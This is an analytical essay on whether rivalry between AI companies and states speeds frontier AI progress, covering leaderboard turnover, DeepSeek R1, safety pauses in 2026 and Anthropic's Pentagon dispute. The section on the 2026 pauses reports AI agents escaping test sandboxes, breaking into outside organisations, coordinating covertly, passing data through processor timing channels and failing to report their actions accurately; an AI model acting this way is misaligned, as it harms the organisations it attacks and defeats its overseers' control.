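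These numbers exaggerate the contest between companies. Epoch counts a change of leader whenever a new model has a higher estimated score, even if the rise is tiny or one OpenAI model is overtaking another. The table lists the leaders since August 2025, using Epoch's data.

| Leading model | Released | Score | Gain over previous leader | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | | 61 |
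| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 | 0.48 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 | 2.95 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | 1.29 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 1.13 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 | 2.06 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 | 3.38 | still leading in June |

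Only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro clearly took the lead from another company. On 5 February Anthropic and OpenAI both released models that beat the previous leader, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.3 points less than OpenAI's model. Every gain in the table is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, runs from 158 to 170.

### Turnover and speed

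Rapid turnover shows that several developers are near the front, but not that competition is making them move faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two readings of Epoch's count. GPT-4 may have been exceptionally far ahead when it appeared, or competition may have become much fiercer since. New leaders now arrive more often, but with smaller gains. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that leads for seven weeks is overtaken by about 1.9 points (14 × 7/52). A single laboratory that released a model that much better every seven weeks would produce the same rise in the best score.

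GPT-4's long lead looks like better evidence for the competition account. For nearly a year nobody overtook OpenAI, and OpenAI didn't release anything that scored higher either, perhaps because it felt no need to. But the later acceleration began with a new technique. Epoch dates it to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. Reuters had reported in November 2023, while GPT-4 still led, that OpenAI was working on a precursor called Q*. OpenAI therefore started this work before anyone had overtaken it, though it may have feared that someone would.

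### How much a coincidence proves

If a laboratory responds to a rival by launching a finished model three weeks early, the public gets an improvement of about 0.8 points on Epoch's index three weeks sooner. That gain disappears once the original launch date passes. To have a lasting effect, the laboratory would also have to move staff and chips into research.

It is also easy to see a response where there was none. Suppose a laboratory's rivals release 26 models a year at random times. When the laboratory launches a model of its own, the chance that at least one rival launched something in the previous d days is

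P = 1 − e^(−26d/365)

Assuming 26 releases a year at random times, the chance of at least one release is 39 percent in any given week and 81 percent in any 23-day period. The assumed rate is, if anything, too low. Epoch's data include at least 14 releases from the five main American laboratories between January and mid-June 2026, and Chinese developers released about as many.

One launch that follows a rival's by a few days therefore proves very little, but a larger sample could show more. By chance alone, about eight of 20 launches would follow a rival's within a week, and 13 or more would do so only about 2 percent of the time. Finding 13 or more would still mostly be evidence about launch dates.

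### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning models on tests of mathematics and science (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent between 24 and 27 January because investors thought AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

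After DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He did not mention speeding up research. OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, eleven days after R1, but it had already planned to do so. Altman had announced on 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, that o3-mini was finished and would ship in about two weeks, and OpenAI had presented the larger o3 in December.

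A slower response came in August, when OpenAI published GPT-OSS, a family of open-weights models. Taboga describes GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron as American companies' answer to open competition from China. Gemma is a doubtful example, because Google was already publishing Gemma models in 2024. The case for GPT-OSS is stronger. Its larger version scored 140.55 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, scored 150, a gap of about eight months at the recent pace of progress. The new rival may have prompted OpenAI to release open-weights models, but it did not improve OpenAI's best model.

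R1 was mainly a threat to prices, and it never took the lead in capability. According to Epoch AI, American developers made every leading model from 2023 to the first half of 2026. It also found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four months.

Even that threat turned out differently from what investors feared. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, the share of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 percent in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026. But total use grew so much that the four companies' weekly volume rose almost fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, so these figures probably overstate how quickly rivals take business away. They show that a laboratory could lose market share and still have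 good reason to buy more chips, because demand for its models was growing rapidly.

### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored almost three points higher than OpenAI's best model. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to press reports, he told them to concentrate on ChatGPT, especially its speed, reliability and personalisation. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health.

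This is good evidence of a rivalry effect. ChatGPT's customers can hardly have changed what they wanted in two weeks, but the risk of losing them to Google had grown much greater. OpenAI moved people between projects, a bigger step than changing a launch date, and delayed a new source of revenue to do so.

However, most of the work prioritised in the memo would make ChatGPT more pleasant to use rather than more capable. GPT-5.2, which put OpenAI back in the lead, came out on 11 December, about ten days after the memo. That is too little time to develop a frontier model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the company had worked on it for many months, and that the code red had helped but was not the reason for releasing it that week. The dates support her account of when OpenAI developed the model but don't show why it chose that week, and the company had an obvious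 interest in not appearing to panic.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which ranked first. Google also introduced new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The formula above gives a 43 percent chance that some rival would have launched a model in the eight days before Opus 5. The timing was also normal for Anthropic. Opus 5 came out 57 days after its predecessor, compared with 73, 70 and 42 days for the three previous Opus models. If Kimi K3 brought the launch forward at all, it was probably by days.

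Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. Taboga considers the sequence consistent with that idea but finds no public evidence for it. METR's study of Anthropic shows that staff there use stronger models than the public can buy. But a company might hold back a model for safety testing or because it lacks the chips to serve it, so an unreleased model doesn't prove that the company is saving it to answer a competitor.

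Within days, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3. A rival's model is less of a threat to a laboratory when the rival lacks the chips to take over the laboratory's customers.

Share prices suggest which companies investors expected to lose. Between 15 and 17 July, Zhipu AI, which had made the best open model until then, fell 35 percent, and MiniMax fell 17 percent. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell 1.8 and 5 percent, respectively. These movements also reflect company earnings, a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. But the pattern makes sense because Zhipu and MiniMax sell models much like Moonshot's and have little else to sell, while the big American companies also have established products, trusted contracts and customers who would find it hard to switch. In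 mid-2025, customers on OpenRouter paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones that performed about 90 percent as well.

So a new competitor should put the most pressure on the laboratories with the least protection. By late September, Zhipu did have a new model, GLM-5.3, that was slightly ahead of Kimi K3. But it had released a new model every seven to twelve weeks for the past year, so this release too may have followed its normal schedule.

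Progress on Epoch's index continued along the same straight line after R1 and Gemini 3, with no noticeable change in pace. Rivalry could still be making progress faster than it would otherwise be, since constant pressure from rivals would also produce a straight line.

### The pauses of 2026

Laboratories have so many reasons to go faster that it is hard to attribute any speedup to rivals. Slowing down is a harder test of whether competition sets the pace. If it does, we would expect a laboratory that stops to lose something important, and its managers to know this and keep going.

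In the summer and autumn of 2026, several laboratories stopped some of their work, each after its own systems had misbehaved.

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. It had removed their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside it. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents used a software vulnerability to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

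At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, an OpenAI model in training escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and contacted another company's chatbot.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What it released soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
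| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests with outside parties, and the riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the environments | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September; Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, where these involved tools | About 11 days | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |

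The August entries are the companies' own accounts, taken from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI noticed the problem behind the September pause on 20 September and restarted training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. If both are right, OpenAI took 18 days to find out.

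None of the pauses stopped a company altogether. Anthropic suspended only some kinds of training, and the reports describe no interruption for OpenAI's customers. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. Its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the press briefing (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

During the September pause, OpenAI improved its security. It used a great deal of computing power to run agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every service with limited internet access. In one experiment, agents in separate environments passed information to each other without any network connection, through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported further vulnerabilities three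 weeks after training resumed.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and says it will keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards. The models practise on stored copies of web pages instead. This may put OpenAI at a greater disadvantage than the pause did, because it applies to every training run and a rival that still trains on the live web might produce agents that browse better.

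### Whether rivals gained

At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, an 11-day pause would mean about 0.4 points less progress, and a two-week pause about 0.5. Both estimates assume that all progress stopped, which it did not. Losses of this size would be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half as long as a model typically keeps the lead.

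Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra could have hurt OpenAI more, since it did not release a replacement for nearly two months. During that time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI discovered the problem, so Anthropic must have finished the model before the pause began.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) puts Astra's advantage over Claude Fable 5.2 on this test at 5.5 percent, for a twentieth of the price. OpenAI chose which results to publicise, but Epoch's index also had the two models in its top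 two places that month, so OpenAI was still at the front after holding back a model for weeks.

The delay may have cost OpenAI money, but the evidence is weak. In late September OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to press reports. By November the valuation was $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI had put off its stock-market listing until 2027. Investors may have been worried about the incidents, spending or Anthropic's growth, so these changes can't be attributed to the delay alone. These figures also don't measure how many customers chose another company while they waited.

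### What the pauses say about competition

OpenAI stopped training its best models twice in two months, during what Bloomberg calls a "heated battle" with Anthropic. These pauses refute the strongest form of the competition account, that no laboratory can stop while its rivals continue.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that rivalry discourages laboratories from stopping, so they stop only for serious reasons, briefly, and across a narrow range of work. All the pauses fit this description, though they were not purely voluntary. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations, and by late September American regulators and a senator were looking into the matter. OpenAI had to notify more than 100 organizations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A monopolist in the same position would probably have paused too, and might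 have stayed paused for longer.

The August pauses were a particularly easy test because OpenAI and Anthropic held back at about the same time, so each had less reason to fear that the other would pull ahead.

Customer demand also contributed to the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. A business that lets an agent work in its accounts cares about both. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to hold the model back even without rivals or safety concerns, so the decision is partly an effect of demand on the direction of development. It differs sharply from OpenAI's decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

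The restraint ended with the next release. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach the "high" level for AI self-improvement in its own risk classification, meaning it could help speed up AI development. OpenAI tightened its filters and monitoring and released the model anyway, at a lower running cost and a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing may have been deliberate, but with launches this frequent it could easily be chance.

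A more demanding test would be for a laboratory to stop for longer than a typical lead, say three months, while its rivals carried on, but no leading laboratory has done this.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies also explain their decisions, and those explanations are worth more when they cost the speaker something.

Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

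This is the most direct statement of the competition account by any laboratory, since it makes stopping depend on the position of rivals. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the old promise could have cost the company a great deal of money and the new condition is hard to meet. No model since GPT-4 has led for as long as 100 days, so a company can nearly always argue that its lead is not significant.

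Six months later, Anthropic acted more carefully than this reasoning suggests. It paused its riskier training environments in August, even though Kimi K3 had just come close to Anthropic's best models and OpenAI was about to launch GPT-6 Astra. But a partial pause slows development much less than the full pause in the old policy. Rivals may well deter a laboratory from stopping all development without deterring it from fixing a security problem.

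### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to accept evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

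Anthropic acted alone on the proposal that would slow it down least, and made the more demanding one depend on others. A company would do this if it wanted to slow down but feared being overtaken, though it might also do so if it had no wish to slow down and wanted a good reputation shortly before selling shares to the public. Only what happens when rivals agree can distinguish these motives. Altman's reply gave Amodei a chance to seek an agreement, but by November neither company had announced a joint limit on speed, and METR found that the pace of Anthropic's own progress had nearly doubled.

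A coordinated pace would also benefit the leading companies by making it harder for others to catch up. The outside evaluators working in both laboratories could still help by giving each company some information about what the other is doing, which makes restraint easier to maintain in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed three days after the essay, suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, which is a fair example of a company holding back without an agreement. But he also had a clear interest in the matter, because Meta was behind and had more to gain from catching up than from a rule that fixed everyone's speed. Its Muse Spark scored 154.57 on Epoch's index in April 2026, when the leader had 157.91, a gap of roughly three months.

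Laboratories sometimes oppose limits on competition. In July 2026 Nvidia and a large group of American technology companies, including most of the AI laboratories, signed an open letter against banning Chinese open models. According to Taboga, the signatories argued that a ban would weaken the pressure on American suppliers and deprive companies of cheap models. Laboratories that sell closed models were arguing against their own short-term interest. But many of the signatories use open models or sell the chips that run them, and the laboratories publish some open models themselves.

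The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed. The signatories gained public credit for accepting oversight, and perhaps a better chance of avoiding binding rules, without giving up anything to a rival. Earlier that month OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation. This could burden it more than the accord, but rules that bind every company also protect careful ones from less careful competitors, and large companies can afford the lawyers more easily than small ones.

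The leaders of rival companies say they would go slower if the others did, much as the competition account holds. They know more about their situation than outsiders do, but they also benefit from being believed, because blaming competitors lets them avoid responsibility for their own speed.

### What outside experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts, most of whom don't run laboratories. They rated 24 risks over the following five years. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that competition will cause catastrophic harm by 2030, if companies and governments carry on as usual, at 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6).

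A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is a fairly low threshold. The risk in the survey was that developers or states would race to release AI systems and so become more likely to release unsafe ones. The survey had no question about whether rivalry is the main reason AI improves. A respondent could rate the danger highly and still believe that capability would grow nearly as fast without a race.

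With "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments, the estimate for competition fell by more than half, to 7 percent. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent, and the one for weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12, both drops of a little over two fifths. The researchers warn that risks with higher estimates have more room to fall, but that can't explain why competition, which started lower, fell by as many points. The experts may think that racing is easier to restrain than the technology. But each expert had to imagine the mitigations, and some may have assumed an effective agreement between rivals, which the laboratories haven't managed to reach.

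The researchers call the race a collective-action problem because a developer that slows down for safety bears all the disadvantages, while everyone shares the benefit. Several experts also mentioned the pressure to race and the advantage of being first.

One expert blamed competition for chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. GPT-4o became flattering through training on users' ratings, but competition may have made the problem harder to correct, because a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a rival that doesn't.

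## Military and state rivalry: budgets, contracts and policy

Governments can affect AI development by buying AI systems, paying for research, and changing the conditions under which companies work, such as who may buy advanced chips, how quickly a data centre gets electricity and which rules apply to new models. Purchases and research grants appear in budgets, so they are fairly easy to compare with the laboratories' earnings. The effect of changed conditions is much harder to measure and may well be larger.

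### What the American military pays

In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic describes its agreement as a two-year deal to build prototypes. Actual payments can be far below the $200 million ceiling. When the Department announced OpenAI's agreement, which was to run for about a year, it had committed only about $2 million.

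Better figures for Anthropic come from a lawsuit. Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation* reports that the company tied more than $150 million of annual revenue to existing and expected defence contracts, and expected more than $500 million from the whole public sector in 2026. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) put Anthropic's total revenue at $14 billion a year in February.

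| Military or public money | Yearly amount | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agreement, if paid in full | $100 million | Annualised revenue, third quarter of 2025 ($5.6 billion) | 1.8% |
| The same | $100 million | Annualised revenue, February 2026 ($14 billion) | 0.7% |
| The same | $100 million | Annualised revenue, third quarter of 2026 ($68 billion) | 0.15% |
| Anthropic's existing and expected defence contracts | $150 million | Annualised revenue, February 2026 | 1.1% |
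| Anthropic's expected public-sector revenue | $500 million | Annualised revenue, February 2026 | 3.6% |
| OpenAI's agreement, if paid in full | $200 million | Revenue in 2025 ($13.07 billion) | 1.5% |

These shares leave out what defence contractors pay for AI in their own work. But the direct payments are probably smaller than the figures in the table, because Anthropic's executives had a legal interest in showing large losses. Anthropic now spends more than $100 million a day on computing power.

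The US military spends much more on AI outside the frontier laboratories than on the laboratories themselves. Its budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles. That money can make weapons more capable without funding any large training runs.

Estimates for China are older and rougher. CSET estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. In 2025 analysts at Bank of America forecast that China's capital spending on AI would reach $84 to $98 billion that year, including about $56 billion from the government. If they were right, the Chinese state paid for more than half of the country's investment, a far larger role than the Pentagon plays in American investment. That $56 billion would be about a seventh of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent that year on all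 their capital projects.

### What defence research paid for earlier

Military money mattered more in the past. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (Deranty and Corbin, 2022) calls the military a major driver of American AI since the 1980s, though it cites historians for this and does not measure the military's contribution. Jedlička writes that the internet began as a Cold War project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that money from the internet boom reached the founders of today's AI companies. Developers also trained language models on text that people put on the internet. But the removal test holds the past fixed, and the internet would still exist if defence research ended in late 2026.

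Government spending on defence research can also lead companies to spend more of their own money on research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, examines industries in rich countries and individual French companies. It finds that when a government raised its research funding by 10 percent, companies raised their own research spending by roughly 5 percent. Governments might favour industries that are growing anyway, so the estimate relies on changes in defence spending, which mostly follow wars and politics.

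The finding is a good reason to think that defence research doesn't just replace private research, but it can't be applied directly to frontier laboratories, because it comes from industries in which governments paid for a substantial part of the research. If a laboratory spent $9 billion of its own money on research and got $100 million from the government, the same percentages would mean that another $10 million of public money would bring in $450 million of private money, which is implausible.

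### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from military work, a case that can show how losing a military customer affects a laboratory.

According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the military had already used Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The software company Palantir also ran its most sensitive military work on Claude.

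The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

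On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it considers essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

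The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. Within hours OpenAI had a deal to replace Claude in classified systems, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had asked for similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it later amended its agreements. Sam Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

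### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A federal judge in California suspended the sanctions on 26 March and ruled most of them illegal on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The government's conduct weakened its claim that Anthropic was dangerous. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, a senior Pentagon official was still emailing the company contract language and writing that the two sides were "very close".

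In a 2-to-1 decision, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September. The majority held that the government could act on what Anthropic was able to do to its models, whatever its motives, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains.

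The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products, and that it is unclear how far this duty extends to their ordinary office work.

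In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

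### Whether the blacklisting slowed Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue grew faster than ever. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put annualised revenue above $19 billion on 3 March, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. By 6 April it had passed $30 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026). From mid-February to 6 April, annualised revenue rose by an average of more than $300 million a day, about twice the $150 million that Anthropic had expected from defence contracts.

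Anthropic lost, or at least feared losing, some commercial business. Republic World reports that one partner switched to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million ran into trouble, one customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. Together these come to roughly $300 million, twice the value of the defence contracts, although some of the deals may have gone through later.

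Anthropic's finance chief warned that the sanctions could cost the company "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $3 billion would have been 20 times the value of the defence contracts and about a fifth of the company's annualised revenue in February. This suggests that a government's influence over other customers is worth more than its own orders.

Anthropic's models did not fall behind either. The company released its next Opus model at about the usual interval and announced Mythos, a more powerful model, less than six weeks after Trump's order. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed covers the year from October 2025, which includes the whole dispute.

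All of this fits the view that military revenue hardly affects how fast a leading laboratory develops AI, but several other things changed at the same time.

The widest sanctions were in force for only 27 days before the California judge suspended them. The publicity also brought Anthropic customers. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose to almost four times the previous day's rate after OpenAI announced its deal, while Claude downloads rose 51 percent over the weekend. But most of Anthropic's revenue growth came from businesses, and its programming tool, Claude Code, was a major reason for it. The dispute may have increased revenue growth slightly or even reduced it.

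The models of spring 2026 are also a weak test, because Anthropic had probably done much of the work on them before February. A lasting loss of revenue would show up later, in smaller chip orders. Some agencies also never fully stopped using Anthropic's models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos in April.

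The main limitation is that military demand moved to OpenAI rather than disappearing. The episode shows that one laboratory can do without the Pentagon, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if no military wanted AI. I would expect the direct financial effect to be small in that case too, because defence contracts are such a small part of both companies' revenue.

### What military users ask for

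The Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed about what the military may do with Claude, not about how capable it was. The department wanted a model with fewer restrictions. Hegseth told Anthropic's managers that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and a senior official told Axios that competing models "are just behind".

Anthropic had already met part of that demand by building Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that had fewer safeguards than the commercial version. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial model in 2025, Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to find a workaround. Government customers therefore change how models behave, but mostly in versions that ordinary users never see.

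AI laboratories also learn less from military users than from programmers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see what the military types into Claude, and that a model stays the same after delivery. The Pentagon tests each new model itself and sends Anthropic feedback and requests. Anthropic can act on those, but it cannot collect millions of accepted and rejected answers from military users, as Cursor does from programmers.

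State rivalry can influence a laboratory without any contract. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, in order to defend America's lead in AI. That is more than it expected to earn from its defence contracts in a year. Anthropic made this claim while defending its patriotism, and it also has a commercial interest in keeping its models away from Chinese competitors who might copy them. Still, the claim suggests that managers' beliefs about China can matter more than Pentagon revenue.

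### Export controls

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, and tightened the rules a year later. These controls are the clearest case of a state changing the conditions in which its rivals develop AI.

US export controls constrained Chinese developers. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections to comply with the first version of the rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Smuggling made up some of the shortage. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

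It is harder to say how much the controls have held back Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China 15 percent. Suppose Chinese laboratories know the same training methods as American ones but have a fifth of the computing power. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example of growth accounting, they would be behind by

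ln 5 / ln 15 = 0.59 years

or about seven months. Epoch found the same average lag between the best Chinese and American models.

The match is partly luck, because a country's total stock of chips does not directly measure the size of its largest training run, and some Chinese laboratories have caught up by copying the answers of American models. Still, the calculation shows that the chip shortage is large enough to explain the lag. Export controls are only one cause of the shortage, since American companies also spend far more. If China could buy any chip it wanted, the gap would probably shrink but not close.

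Export controls could speed up or slow down progress on the leading American models. Chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to American laboratories, which want more than they can get. But in Harris and Vickers's model, a leader works less hard when its closest follower falls further behind. Neither effect has been large enough to change the trend on Epoch's index.

### China as a reason not to slow down

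American officials often cite competition with China as their reason for rejecting limits on AI. The Trump administration called its 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance that year whether the government might need to pause AI development, he replied that China might not do the same. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, arguing that American companies had to be free of burdensome rules to win a race with the country's adversaries.

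States could affect the rate of AI development most through their decisions about whether to regulate it. A strict licensing law could slow every American laboratory at once, which no single customer or competitor can do. If fear of China prevents such a law, state rivalry is an important driver even though the Pentagon buys very little.

It is hard to know whether the United States would regulate AI more strictly without competition from China. It did not regulate social media or search engines strictly when no foreign rival was close. AI companies have also become important to the stock market and economic growth, so the government would have reasons to leave them alone even without a foreign rival. Officials may cite China because it is their most persuasive argument against regulation.

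The Trump administration's decisions on chips suggest that it has priorities other than beating China to superintelligence. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government received a quarter of the revenue. A government that believed the next few years would decide a contest for world power would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips it needs to compete. Supporters of the policy reply that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei, China's main chip designer. That is a coherent strategy for commercial competition, but it would be an odd way to try to build superintelligence first.

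### What China's government is trying to build

American policy often assumes that China's government is racing towards AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

There is some evidence that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. Beijing's city government has published measures to promote it. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that AGI, or something beyond it, is their goal. Researchers at CSET argue that China is pursuing a different route to AGI, through robots and other systems that act in the physical world, and that Americans may overlook it because they look only for large language models.

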